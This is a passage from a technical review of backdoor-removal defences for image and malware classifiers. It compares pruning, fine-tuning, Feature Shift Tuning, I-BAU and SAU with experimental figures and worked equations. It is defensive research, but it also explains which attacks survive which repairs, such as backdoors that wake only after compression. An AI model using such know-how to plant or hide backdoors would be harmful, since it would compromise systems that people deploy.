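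With 500 clean images and 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, the method cut average attack success from 96.3% to 5.0%, and clean accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%. Adversarial Neuron Pruning left average attack success at 14.2%, and fine-pruning left it at 56.5%. Much of the lead over Adversarial Neuron Pruning comes from one attack, which makes the internal features of triggered images collide with those of clean ones. That attack still succeeded 74.8% of the time after Adversarial Neuron Pruning, compared with 1.8% after the new method. Without it, the averages are 8.7% for Adversarial Neuron Pruning and 5.3% for the new method. The new method still removed fewer neurons in every case, such as 41 instead of 94 for BadNets.

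When Li and colleagues enlarged the clean set from 500 images to 5,000, clean accuracy fell from nearly 90% to below 30% for some attacks, perhaps because longer unlearning led the method to prune ordinary neurons by mistake. They also report that the method had trouble when the attacker poisoned 1% of the data or less, and with compact architectures such as EfficientNet.

TSBD, a two-stage method from 2024, drops the recovery step and looks at the unlearning itself. Lin, Liu and colleagues, in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, measure how far unlearning on clean data moves the weights of each neuron,

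$$\text{NWC}_k = \sum_i \left| \theta^{\text{unlearned}}_{k,i} - \theta^{\text{original}}_{k,i} \right|,$$

where $i$ runs over the weights of neuron $k$. As researchers who had planted the backdoors themselves, they could also unlearn on triggered images and compare. The neurons that moved most in one kind of unlearning tended to move most in the other, so a ranking from clean data can stand in for one that needs the trigger. They show this for four attacks, in the last convolutional layer of a PreAct-ResNet-18.

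This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, who expect clean unlearning to leave the backdoor neurons largely unchanged, but Lin and colleagues' measurements suggest how both can be right. During clean unlearning, activations on triggered images rose while activations on clean images hardly changed. The weights of backdoor neurons may therefore change a lot, but in a way that strengthens the backdoor until it overrides the ordinary task.

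TSBD returns to the original network and sets weights to zero, but only the most-changed weights within the top-ranked neurons. Those neurons may also serve the ordinary task, so deleting them whole would cost accuracy. It then fine-tunes on the clean set with the loss

$$L + \lambda \lVert \nabla L \rVert_2,$$

which penalises large gradients. Lin and colleagues add the penalty because they found that ordinary fine-tuning can bring the backdoor back, and that neurons in backdoored networks have larger gradients than those in clean ones. With 5% of the training data as the clean set, they report better overall results than competing repairs against eight attacks on three datasets. The method's apparent gains in clean accuracy are less impressive, since Xu and colleagues found that it also "gains" on a never-poisoned network.

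The size of the weights offers another signal. Ordinary training shrinks weights that do little, so a filter's size roughly tracks its usefulness. Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, found that most backdoor filters are larger than clean filters that matter equally to the ordinary task. This alone was enough against BadNets and WaNet, but some stronger attacks produced small backdoor filters, and for those they had to add an unlearning step. (Another method needs no clean data at all, and ranks channels by how strongly they can react to a change in their input.)

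### A malware classifier and a list of neurons to keep

PBP repairs malware classifiers that an attacker has backdoored so that triggered malware passes as harmless. It uses the mean and variance of each layer's activations, which batch normalisation recorded during training, when poisoned examples were present. The defender trains a fresh network on clean data both to classify programs and to reproduce these statistics, and treats the neurons with the largest gradients during this training as suspects. The defender then adds random noise to the original network's weights and fine-tunes it, alternating ordinary steps with steps that reverse the gradient for the suspect neurons.

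Nguyen and colleagues used 10% of the training data as the clean set. On AndroZoo, a collection of Android apps, attack success fell from between 83% and 100% to between 0.9% and 13.3%, depending on the amount of poisoned data. On EMBER, a set of Windows programs, it fell from about 99% to between 15% and 18%, while five kinds of fine-tuning left it at 99% or more. Clean accuracy dropped by about two percentage points in each case, because the repaired models flagged more harmless programs as malware.

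The EMBER figures reflect more than the backdoor. That attack builds its trigger from features typical of harmless programs, and Nguyen and colleagues found that even a classifier trained without poison passed up to 90% of the triggered malware. A score of 15% is far below that, so PBP probably made the classifier more likely to flag any program as malware, which may be welcome but is not the same as removing a backdoor. The AndroZoo results are better evidence, because the clean classifier there passed only 0.01% of the triggered malware.

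*CL-Guard* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) looks for neurons to keep rather than neurons to remove. It traces each clean prediction back through the layers to estimate how much every neuron contributed. It grades the neurons first for each image, then for each class and finally for the whole network, and keeps 60% of them as critical. Training on clean data with the rest switched off strengthens the critical neurons. This lowers accuracy, so a second stage trains a sparse network and a full one together. The two share their feature layers but have separate final classifiers, and each learns partly from the other's outputs.

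With 10% of the training data, average attack success over 11 attacks on CIFAR-10 was 2.6%, and clean accuracy stayed at about 92.5%. On Tiny ImageNet, average attack success over nine attacks was 2.1%, but accuracy fell from 57.2% to 52.5%. Choosing the critical neurons at random gave worse results, so the grading helps. Yet CL-Guard assumes that backdoor neurons matter little to clean predictions, which is close to the assumption behind fine-pruning. A neuron that serves both tasks would be graded as critical. Xiao and colleagues accept that this happens to some neurons, and rely on the later training to weaken those neurons' links to the trigger.

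### Logit-Margin Repulsion and backdoors that wake on compression

Logit-Margin Repulsion, also from 2026, works on the network's final scores. A logit is the raw score for a class before the network converts its scores into probabilities, and a trigger works by raising the target class's logit above all the others. Yang, Xu and colleagues, in *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, use clean unlearning to identify the target class $c$, as Li and colleagues do. They then train the original network on clean images from the other classes with a loss that includes

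$$\max\left(0,\; z_c - \max_{j \neq c} z_j + m_1\right),$$

where $z_j$ is the logit for class $j$. The term is zero only when the target class trails the leading class by at least $m_1$, which they set to 3. A trigger then has to lift the target class much further to win.

The first phase also makes the network worse at recognising genuine members of class $c$. The second phase therefore prunes the inputs to the final layer whose weights towards class $c$ changed most in the first phase, then fine-tunes briefly on all classes. Pruning before fine-tuning removes the features through which fine-tuning would most easily restore the backdoor. With 1% clean data, average attack success over nine ordinary attacks on CIFAR-10 fell from 96.8% to 0.5%, and clean accuracy fell from 95.6% to 95.0%. The result depends heavily on the margin. In a BadNets test with settings too mild for ordinary fine-tuning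 to succeed, raising the margin from 1 to 10 cut attack success from 70% to 5%. The method needs a single target class, so it would not suit a backdoor that sends each class to a different label.

Yang and colleagues also tested backdoors that stay inactive until the network is compressed. Engineers often compress a network before putting it on a phone or a camera, by pruning it or by quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. An attacker can train the full network so that it doesn't respond to the trigger but its compressed version does. In one such network, the attack success rate was 0.40% before compression, no higher than in a matching network that was never poisoned, and 99.99% after 50% pruning.

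They applied each repair to the full network, compressed the result, and then measured attack success:

| Repair before compression | Pruned by half | 8-bit weights | 8-bit weights, attack trained with a clean teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.73% | 99.58% |
| Fine-pruning | 83.01% | 84.00% | 8.52% |
| Reconstructive Neuron Pruning | 7.56% | 0.54% | 80.49% |
| Logit-Margin Repulsion | 1.54% | 0.47% | 0.14% |

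The older repairs worked in some columns and failed in others. A low attack success rate therefore applies only to the tested version of the network, and a network that will be compressed needs testing after compression. Pruning a network to repair it might even activate such a backdoor. Pruning of 30% to 90% activates the attack in the first column. Adversarial Neuron Pruning typically removes about 5% of the neurons, which is below that range, but a method that prunes more might reach it.

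### Where to stop pruning

Most of these methods rank neurons, and the defender still has to decide how many to prune. The right number depends on the attack. Reconstructive Neuron Pruning removed 28 neurons for the Blended attack and 155 for the feature-collision attack. The attack success rate would show when to stop, but researchers can measure it only because they have the trigger, which the defender lacks.

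Some evaluations have used attack success to set the pruning threshold. BackdoorBench does this for Adversarial Neuron Pruning, and Xu and colleagues call the resulting threshold "an oracle". In the papers on Reconstructive Neuron Pruning and magnitude-based pruning, the researchers tuned the competing methods for the best result on each attack. This favors the competitors and makes the new method's lead more credible, but the competitors' scores then reflect ideal settings that a defender has no way to find. When the threshold is chosen without using attack success, Adversarial Neuron Pruning reduces clean accuracy more, even on a matching model that was never poisoned.

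Clean accuracy is a poor guide to these choices. Wu and Wang varied the number of gradient steps used to find the worst perturbation, with $\epsilon$ at 0.4 and a Blended backdoor:

| Steps | Neurons pruned | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 233 | 93.44% | 0.46% |
| 2 | 239 | 94.07% | 1.30% |
| 5 | 281 | 93.57% | 5.30% |
| 10 | 296 | 94.28% | 31.34% |

The most accurate of these four networks is the one whose backdoor still works almost a third of the time, so a defender can't rely on accuracy to choose among them. This network also had the most neurons pruned, so pruning more neurons doesn't guarantee that the backdoor is removed. Wu and Wang suggest that a strong search with a large $\epsilon$ makes too many neurons look suspicious for the method to pick out the right ones. With $\epsilon$ at 0.1, the pattern reversed, and attack success fell from 65% with one step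 to 0.9% with ten.

A defender can choose these settings without the trigger. One way is to fix the threshold in advance. For BadNets, Wu and Wang found that any mask threshold from 0.2 to 0.5 worked on four network designs, whereas the right share of neurons to prune differed between designs. (For the smallest design, MobileNet-V2, they had to halve $\epsilon$ because the optimisation failed to converge, which a defender could notice from clean data.) The defender can also plant a known backdoor in another network, find settings that remove it, and use them on the suspect network. The value of $\alpha$ that suited BadNets also suited Blended. Li and colleagues prune until the loss of clean accuracy becomes unacceptable, as in fine-pruning, and Li, Jiang and Yi adjust their threshold so that it always removes 30 neurons.

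It is doubtful that settings carry over well from one laboratory to another. Xiao and colleagues ran Adversarial Neuron Pruning on a PreAct-ResNet-18 with BackdoorBench's default settings and ten times as many clean images as Wu and Wang used. Average attack success over 11 attacks was still 81.5%. For BadNets, it was 86.2%, compared with 0.45% in Wu and Wang's work, and clean accuracy fell from 91.7% to 58.4%. These results are hard to reconcile with a threshold chosen by attack success, so something else in the set-up probably differed.

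Results for Reconstructive Neuron Pruning vary similarly against DFST, an attack that builds its trigger into the network's internal features. All three papers that tested the method against DFST used CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 and 1% clean data. Attack success after the repair was 4.6% in the paper that introduced the method, 25.7% in Li, Jiang and Yi's paper, and 99.9% in the paper by Yang and colleagues, who planted the backdoors in networks that had already finished training. A defender with a single suspect network cannot tell which of these results to expect.

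## When fine-tuning on clean data removes a backdoor

Pruning requires the defender to decide which neurons to remove and how many. Plain fine-tuning, which trains the whole network further on the clean set with the ordinary loss, avoids both decisions. Results so far have been mixed. In Liu and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning removed the backdoor from the face network but barely weakened the one in the traffic-sign network.

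### Forgetting, and the objection to it

Fine-tuning a network on new data changes weights that its earlier behaviors relied on, and behaviors that the new data doesn't exercise tend to fade. No image in the clean set activates the backdoor, so fine-tuning should gradually remove it while preserving performance on the ordinary task.

The objection is that training on clean data does little to change the backdoor, because a backdoored network already classifies clean images well. Its clean loss is therefore low and the gradients are small. The gradients are zero for neurons that are inactive on clean images. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) tracked the loss on clean images and the loss on triggered images, measured against the attacker's label, while fine-tuning networks with four different backdoors. Removing a backdoor should raise the loss on triggered images.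 That loss stayed low for most of the attacks, with BadNets the exception, even though fine-tuning used all the available clean samples. A survey, *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), describes a related measurement in which fine-tuning hardly changed the size of the weights.

Backdoor weights that the clean loss ignores will not fade on their own in so short a time. Most training recipes include weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. A weight with no gradient then follows

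$$w_{t+1} = (1 - \eta\lambda)\, w_t,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. Suppose $\eta$ is 0.01, $\lambda$ is 0.0005, and the defender goes through 2,500 clean images ten times in batches of 125. That makes 200 steps, and the weight shrinks by 0.1%. Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, can raise this to about 1%. A backdoor that wins by a wide margin will survive that. Fine-tuning therefore has to work by changing weights that the backdoor shares with the ordinary task, or earlier layers that feed it.

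### The learning rate

Sha, He and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, found that the result of fine-tuning depends on what the user does with the network. Some users download only an encoder, the part that turns images into features, and train it with a new classifier for their own task. Attacks on encoders normally assume that the user leaves the encoder unchanged. When Sha and colleagues trained the encoder and classifier together, attack success in one test fell from 99.8% to 12.7% within one epoch (one pass through the data).

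Other users adapt a complete classifier to new classes by replacing its final layer. In that setting, ordinary fine-tuning reduced a BadNets backdoor from 94.5% to 22.1% in 100 epochs. (Gu and colleagues' backdoor survived a similar move from American to Swedish signs, but they had retrained only the final layers.)

A backdoor is hardest to remove by fine-tuning when the user keeps the network for its original task, which is the usual setting in research on repair. In this setting, Sha and colleagues fine-tuned on a clean version of the entire training set for 100 epochs, and a Blended backdoor still succeeded 97.8% of the time. Attack success depended heavily on the learning rate. It stayed high for 100 epochs at 0.0001, fell gradually at 0.001, and collapsed within one epoch at 0.1. High learning rates also lowered clean accuracy.

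Super-fine-tuning, the remedy from Sha and colleagues, alternates between large and small training steps. The learning rate rises linearly from 0.0003 to 0.1, falls back, and repeats the cycle. After ten epochs the peak drops to 0.001. The large steps are meant to disrupt the backdoor and the small ones to restore accuracy. On CIFAR-10, this cut the Blended backdoor's success rate from over 99% to about 8%, with clean accuracy at 93.7%. Sha and colleagues consider 8% normal for a clean network. However, Xu and colleagues measured 2% to 3% for networks never trained on the Blended trigger, so a weak remnant of the backdoor may have survived.

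The paper's title overstates its results. With 10% of the training data, twice the usual clean set, super-fine-tuning left the Blended backdoor with an attack success rate of 95.4%. Raising the peak learning rate to 0.3 removed almost all the backdoors at this data size, but it lowered the Blended network's clean accuracy from 91.9% to 88.1%.

Xu and colleagues found a similarly sharp dependence with a smaller clean set. They trained 14 CIFAR-10 networks with a BadNets backdoor and fine-tuned each for ten epochs on 5% of the training data. They counted a backdoor as removed if the attack success rate was at most 5%.

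| Learning rate | Networks cleared | Average attack success left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 of 14 | 85.6% |
| 0.02 | 1 of 14 | 61.3% |
| 0.05 | 14 of 14 | 1.8% |

The highest learning rate lowered clean accuracy by about four points. Wu and Wang had found the same trade-off in their comparison, where high learning rates removed most backdoors but reduced accuracy by seven points. Since the defender cannot see when the backdoor disappears, the safe choice is a learning rate high enough to lower clean accuracy.

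### The trigger and the attacker's training recipe

The same fine-tuning procedure can remove one attack's backdoor but not another's. On BackdoorBench networks with 10% poisoning, Xu and colleagues applied fine-tuning, fine-pruning and attention distillation, which trains the network to imitate the internal activity of a fine-tuned copy. Each method removed the BadNets backdoor from all 11 networks.

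They then tried the three methods on 23 networks with four other backdoors: Blended, LF, and two others, one that hides its trigger in the image's frequencies and one that adds a faint reflection. The methods removed the backdoor in one of the 69 resulting cases. The dataset, network design, poisoning rate and repair settings were the same as for BadNets, so the difference in results comes from the attacks.

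Results counted as "not cleared" vary widely. The Blended attack still succeeded 87.5% of the time on average after fine-tuning, 67.6% after attention distillation and 13.0% after fine-pruning. The last figure is well above the level of a clean network, but the attack now fails most of the time.

A backdoor can be easy to remove even when its trigger covers the whole image instead of a patch. WaNet warps the entire image, and the three methods removed its backdoor in 21 of the 24 cases where it had worked properly to begin with.

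Fine-tuning doesn't always remove BadNets either. In a second set of networks, which Xu and colleagues trained with their own code, fine-tuning with BackdoorBench's settings removed BadNets from only one of eight. Average attack success afterwards was 36.9%, compared with 1.5% for the BackdoorBench networks. The patch and the amount of clean data were the same, but BackdoorBench trains the attacked network for 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.01 with 10% poisoned data, while Xu and colleagues trained theirs for 40 epochs at 0.1 with 5%.

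To find the cause, they trained new networks with BackdoorBench's recipe, three for each variant. With the full recipe, fine-tuning reduced average attack success to 2.0%. With the lower learning rate but only 40 epochs, fine-tuning reduced it to 13.2% and removed the backdoor from one of the three networks. The attacker's learning rate therefore doesn't fully explain the result. The full recipe also produced a slightly weaker backdoor, with 90% attack success before repair instead of 95%, and three networks are too few to separate the effect of the weaker backdoor from that of longer training.

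The step size at the end of the attacker's training also affects whether the backdoor can be removed. For BadNets, BackdoorBench normally reduces the step size towards the end. When Xu and colleagues kept it constant, the three repair methods removed the backdoor in 15 of 33 cases, rather than all 33. One possible reason is that fine-tuning at a step size of 0.01 easily disturbs a network whose training ended with tiny steps, whereas a network trained at 0.01 throughout has already kept its backdoor through steps of that size. Xu and colleagues did not test this or any other explanation.

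### Less poison, harder repair

Min, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, found that backdoors planted with fewer poisoned images were harder to remove, though one might expect them to be weaker. They planted four backdoors in ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, with the poisoned share ranging from 0.5% to 20%, and compared two simple repairs, plain fine-tuning and linear probing. Linear probing retrains only the final layer, or head.

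Fine-tuning and linear probing both worked when at least 10% of the training data was poisoned. Linear probing brought attack success below 5% on every attack and lowered accuracy by at most 2.5 points. At 5% poisoning or less, both methods failed on BadNets, Blended and SSBA, and they began to fail on the clean-label patch just below 5% poisoning. BadNets was the easiest of the four backdoors to remove at high poisoning rates but the hardest at 1%, where it still succeeded 99.8% of the time after fine-tuning.

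A high poisoning rate doesn't guarantee that fine-tuning will remove a backdoor, however. At a 10% poisoning rate, Min and colleagues removed the Blended backdoor with learning rates of 0.01 to 0.03, while Xu and colleagues, using 0.01, cleared none of their eight Blended networks. The two groups' networks differed even before repair. With 1% BadNets poisoning, Min and colleagues reached 100% attack success, but none of Xu and colleagues' five BackdoorBench networks reached 90%. A threshold measured with one training recipe may not hold for another, and a defender doesn't know the recipe or the poisoning rate.

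To explain their result, Min and colleagues plotted the features that reach the head under the Blended attack. They used t-SNE, a technique that arranges high-dimensional data in a plane so that similar points lie close together. Triggered images formed their own cluster at 10% poisoning but were mixed with genuine images of the target class at 1%.

Mixing would certainly defeat linear probing. Let $\phi(x)$ be the features of image $x$ and $W$ the weights of the head, so that the class scores are $W\phi(x)$. If a triggered frog $\tilde{x}$ has nearly the same features as a genuine airplane $x'$, then

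$$W\phi(\tilde{x}) \approx W\phi(x')$$

for any moderate $W$. Every such head that recognises the airplane also calls the frog an airplane, however the defender trains it. The earlier layers have to change, and at low poisoning rates plain fine-tuning did not change them enough.

### Feature Shift Tuning

To test this diagnosis, Min and colleagues replaced the head with random weights, which forced the features to change because the old ones no longer produced the right answers. In one version, they then trained the whole network. In the other, they kept the random head fixed and trained only the layers before it, the feature extractor. The second version removed far more of the backdoors but reduced accuracy more, since the features had to fit an arbitrary head.

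Feature Shift Tuning is a compromise between the two. It starts with a random head and trains everything, but penalises the new head for resembling the old one:

$$\min_{\theta, w}\; L(\theta, w) + \alpha \langle w, w^{\text{ori}} \rangle \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert w \rVert = \lVert w^{\text{ori}} \rVert.$$

Here $L$ is the loss on the clean set, $\theta$ the weights of the feature extractor, $w$ the new head and $w^{\text{ori}}$ the old one, with each head written as one long list of numbers. The angle brackets multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. Because both heads have the same length, the result depends only on the angle $\gamma$ between them:

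$$\langle w, w^{\text{ori}} \rangle = \lVert w^{\text{ori}} \rVert^2 \cos\gamma.$$

The penalty is largest when the new head points the same way as the old one and smallest when it points the opposite way. Without the length limit, the network could lower the penalty indefinitely by making the head larger. The procedure is:

1. Replace the head with random weights and keep the feature extractor.
2. On a batch of clean images, move $\theta$ one step in the direction that lowers $L$.
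3. Using the same batch, move $w$ one step in the direction that lowers $L$ plus the penalty. The penalty's part of this step is always $-\eta\alpha w^{\text{ori}}$, a constant push away from the old head.
4. Rescale $w$ to the length of the old head.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, for ten epochs on CIFAR-10.

This partly answers the objection to plain fine-tuning, where the clean loss is already low with the old head, so the features tend to change little. The penalty keeps the new head away from the old one, so the clean loss starts high and its gradients reshape the feature extractor. The objective doesn't include triggered images, so the method still relies on the change in features to break the trigger's link to the target class.

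These are the attack success rates with 1% poisoning on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | No repair | Linear probing | Fine-tuning | New head, all layers trained | New head fixed, extractor trained | Feature Shift Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 16.7% | 3.2% | 0.01% |
| Blended | 98.1% | 99.0% | 82.4% | 61.2% | 8.5% | 0.19% |
| SSBA | 79.5% | 82.4% | 30.2% | 21.0% | 5.6% | 0.56% |
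| Clean-label patch | 99.2% | 100% | 94.8% | 89.9% | 65.0% | 0.30% |
| Average clean accuracy | 94.7% | 94.2% | 92.6% | 93.6% | 91.8% | 93.3% |

Across 19 combinations of attack and poisoning rate, with rates no higher than 5%, Feature Shift Tuning cut average attack success from 87.8% to 0.5% using 1,000 clean images, while clean accuracy fell by one point. Adversarial Neuron Pruning left average attack success at 7.9%, mostly because it failed almost completely in one clean-label case. Against an attack designed to make triggered and clean features overlap, Feature Shift Tuning also cut attack success from 83.0% to 1.4%. Results on German traffic signs were similar. On Tiny ImageNet, with a different kind of network (a Swin Transformer), average attack success fell from 95.4% to 0.2%, but clean accuracy dropped from 85.2% to 79.7%.

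The penalty strength, $\alpha$, was 0.2 on CIFAR-10 and 0.001 on Tiny ImageNet. A defender would have to choose it for each task, although Min and colleagues found that a wide range of values worked on the same dataset. A stronger penalty should shift the features more, so as a rough guide, the defender can increase $\alpha$ until clean accuracy suffers.

Some repaired networks have suspiciously low attack success rates. After Feature Shift Tuning, the rate for BadNets on CIFAR-10 was between 0.00% and 0.02%. Xu and colleagues' comparison networks for BadNets, which were never poisoned, scored between 0.66% and 0.90% through ordinary errors alone. The two sets of networks are not directly comparable, but a rate so far below normal error suggests that the repaired networks may still respond to the patch, now treating it as evidence against the target class. Even when the rate is low, the backdoor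 could also return with further training. In *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) point to earlier work that found this weakness in repaired models.

In Min and colleagues' experiments, replacing the head and steering it away from its old weights worked much better than plain fine-tuning. The results are weaker evidence for the diagnosis, because the comparisons change both how far the weights move and how well clean and triggered features are separated. A new head makes the clean loss high, which produces large gradients and moves many weights a long way. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* found that moving the weights away from their starting point can itself weaken a backdoor while preserving accuracy, so the distance may matter more than the separation.

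Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, report an attack with a different trigger for each image that keeps much of its success after Feature Shift Tuning. They attribute this to placing triggered inputs where clean data is sparse and gives fine-tuning little to correct. Their explanation implies that separating triggered inputs from clean ones protects a backdoor, whereas Min and colleagues hold that it makes removal easier. Both may be partly right. No new head can tell triggered and clean images apart if they have the same features. A suitable head exists if they share none, but clean images provide no gradient toward it. Fine-tuning may therefore work best when the features overlap enough for clean data to affect the backdoor, but not so much that the network can't separate the two kinds of image.

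## Fine-tuning against worst-case perturbations

Fine-tuning on clean images often fails to remove a backdoor because none of those images activates it. Before each training step, several repair methods therefore search for the small change that most increases the network's loss on the clean set. Some change the images and others change the weights. Both kinds then train the network to give the right answers despite the change. If the backdoor is the easiest way to make the network fail, the search should activate it and the training should weaken it.

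The scheme comes from adversarial training, a defence against adversarial examples. These are ordinary images with a small, computed change that makes a network misclassify them. Networks without backdoors have adversarial examples too, so the search may find a weakness that the attacker did not plant.

Trigger reconstruction also involves a search, but a narrower one. Neural Cleanse runs a separate search for each class that the attacker might have chosen as the target. A worst-case search needs no target class and looks for any perturbation that makes the model answer wrongly. It starts again after every training step, and the perturbation it finds doesn't have to resemble the trigger.

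### One round of search and repair

Take a network with a single neuron that serves both the ordinary task and the backdoor:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(p + uq), \qquad u = 4.$$

As before, $p$ measures resemblance to an airplane, $q$ is 1 if the white square is present, and the answer is "airplane" when the score $z$ is above 2. A frog with $p = 0.5$ scores 0.5 when clean and 4.5 with the square. Plain fine-tuning on the clean frog with the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}z^2$ never changes $u$, because the gradient for $u$ is $zq$ and $q$ is zero.

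Now let the search change $p$ and $q$ by up to 0.5 each. Raising either one raises the loss, so the search moves both to the limit. This gives $p = 1$, $q = 0.5$ and $z = 3$, and the network calls the frog an airplane. Of the 2.5 points added to the score, 2 came through the weight that serves the backdoor. The gradient for $u$ is now 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, and a training step of size 0.4 lowers $u$ to 3.4. Each further round repeats the search with the new weight:

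| Round | Worst-case score | Gradient for $u$ | $u$ after the step | Score of the frog with the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 1.50 | 3.40 | 3.90 |
| 2 | 2.70 | 1.35 | 2.86 | 3.36 |
| 3 | 2.43 | 1.22 | 2.37 | 2.87 |
| 4 | 2.19 | 1.09 | 1.94 | 2.44 |
| 5 | 1.97 | 0.98 | 1.54 | 2.04 |
| 6 | 1.77 | 0.89 | 1.19 | 1.69 |

After six rounds the trigger no longer works, although the network never trained on a complete white square. (The table follows only $u$. A real training step would also lower the weight on $p$, and clean airplanes would have to push it back up, which is one way these methods lose accuracy.)

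The search can also miss the backdoor. Suppose the square has its own neuron, $\text{ReLU}(4q - 1)$, as in the earlier example of a dormant neuron. This neuron outputs zero until $q$ exceeds 0.25, so a search that starts from the unchanged frog image gets no gradient from it. A random start can avoid this problem if it puts $q$ above 0.25, but that is impossible if $q$ is limited to 0.2.

### One change for all images

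A trigger usually works on any image, whereas adversarial training computes a different change for each one. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, therefore look for a single change $\delta$ that does the most damage across the whole clean set. Their method, I-BAU, solves

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le C} H(\delta, \theta),$$

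where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $C$ limits the size of the change, and $H$ is the average loss over the clean set with $\delta$ added to every image.

This comes close to reconstructing a trigger, since a pattern that makes a network fail on every image is nearly a trigger by definition. Zeng and colleagues describe the older reconstruction methods as a special case of their objective, in which the defender solves the inner and outer problems separately. With I-BAU, the defender doesn't have to guess a target class, which helps when there are many. In a CIFAR-10 network planted with seven triggers, each with a different target, Neural Cleanse found no trigger, while I-BAU cut average attack success from 98.4% to 13.0%.

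The "implicit" part of the name refers to how I-BAU computes the training step. The worst change depends on the weights, so the full gradient has two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta H + \left(\frac{\partial \delta}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_\delta H.$$

Adversarial training drops the term on the right. That is harmless if the search has reached a point where $\nabla_\delta H$ is zero, but a search of a few steps rarely gets that far. I-BAU keeps the term and estimates the missing factor from

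$$\frac{\partial \delta}{\partial \theta} = -\left(\nabla^2_{\delta\delta} H\right)^{-1} \nabla^2_{\delta\theta} H.$$

This formula is exact only where $\nabla_\delta H$ is zero, which is where nobody needs it. Elsewhere it is an approximation, and Zeng and colleagues defend it by pointing out that similar optimisation methods tolerate rough estimates of curvature. The procedure is:

1. Start with $\delta = 0$ and take a few gradient steps that raise the average loss, keeping $\delta$ within the limit.
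2. Estimate $\partial\delta/\partial\theta$ with a few rounds of an iterative solver.
3. Move the weights one step against the full gradient.
4. Repeat from step 1.

The I-BAU paper also reports results for a simpler version that alternates ordinary training steps with an existing method for finding shared perturbations. Over 20 runs, attack success fell slowly and erratically, whereas one round of I-BAU could be enough. The two versions differ in both the perturbation search and the gradient, so the comparison doesn't show how much the implicit gradient contributes.

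With 5,000 clean images and 20% poisoning, I-BAU reduced the attack success rate of seven single-target backdoors on CIFAR-10 from 98% or more to between 3.4% and 18.3%. Most of these scores are near chance, which Zeng and colleagues put at 10%, apparently because their test includes images that already belong to the target class. On German traffic signs, where chance is 2.3%, attack success fell to between 0.2% and 5.1%. With only 100 clean images, I-BAU still reduced attack success for one of the Trojan backdoors on CIFAR-10 to 4.0%, though clean accuracy dropped by eight points.

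### Mistakes that two networks share

Triggers such as Input-Aware's differ from image to image, so a single $\delta$ may not imitate them. Computing a separate perturbation for each image would cover them, but it also gives the search far more ways to find ordinary adversarial examples. *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) filters these out by comparison with a frozen copy of the original backdoored network.

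If a backdoor trigger still works after the repair, the original and repaired networks both misclassify an image containing it in the same way, for example by labeling a frog as an airplane. An altered image that only the repaired network misclassifies, or that the two networks misclassify differently, cannot contain such a trigger. Training the network to resist those images lowers its accuracy and does not help remove the backdoor.

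The same reasoning gives a bound. Let $R_{\text{bd}}$ be the attack success rate of the repaired network and $R_{\text{adv}}$ the share of images that some permitted change can make it misclassify. Let $R_{\text{sub}}$ be a stricter version of $R_{\text{adv}}$ that counts only shared mistakes on images where the trigger originally worked. Then

$$R_{\text{bd}} \le R_{\text{sub}} \le R_{\text{adv}},$$

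provided that the trigger is itself a permitted change. A defender who lowers $R_{\text{sub}}$ thus limits the backdoor without having to remove every adversarial example.

The method, SAU, approximates this in two steps. For each clean image $x$ with label $y$, it looks for an altered image $\tilde{x}$ that maximises

$$\tfrac{\lambda_3}{2}\left[L(f_\theta(\tilde{x}), y) + L(f_{\text{bd}}(\tilde{x}), y)\right] - \lambda_4\, \text{JS}\!\left(f_\theta(\tilde{x}), f_{\text{bd}}(\tilde{x})\right),$$

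where $f_{\text{bd}}$ is the original network and JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two sets of class probabilities are. The bracket rewards fooling both networks, and the JS term rewards fooling them in the same way. If the original network gives $\tilde{x}$ a wrong label $\tilde{y}$, the repaired network then trains on the clean loss plus

$$-\log\left(1 - p_{\tilde{y}}(\tilde{x}; \theta)\right),$$

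which lowers the probability of that particular wrong answer.

Wei and colleagues used 5% of the training data as the clean set and five search steps per image. On CIFAR-10, attack success fell to 1.5% for BadNets, 6.1% for Blended, 1.3% for Input-Aware and 4.2% for LF. They also replaced each half of the method with its counterpart from ordinary adversarial training, using Tiny ImageNet:

| Search looks for | Training step | BadNets | Blended | LF |
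|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared mistakes | SAU | 0.3% | 0.02% | 0.7% |
| Shared mistakes | Ordinary | 0.3% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Any mistake | SAU | 28.6% | 69.2% | 68.7% |
| Any mistake | Ordinary | 2.5% | 38.0% | 13.7% |

Most of the reduction in attack success comes from the restricted search, while SAU's training step mainly protects accuracy. This is good evidence that an unrestricted search often finds ordinary weaknesses rather than the backdoor.

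SAU worked against WaNet on CIFAR-10 but failed on Tiny ImageNet. Wei and colleagues attribute the failure to the size of the trigger. They let each pixel value change by at most 0.2, while WaNet's largest change averaged 0.17 on CIFAR-10 and 0.35 on Tiny ImageNet. Size can't be the whole explanation, because a white BadNets square also changes many pixels by more than 0.2, and SAU removed that backdoor on both datasets. Training on a weakened version of the trigger may sometimes be enough to remove a backdoor, as in the numerical example.

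### Perturbing the weights

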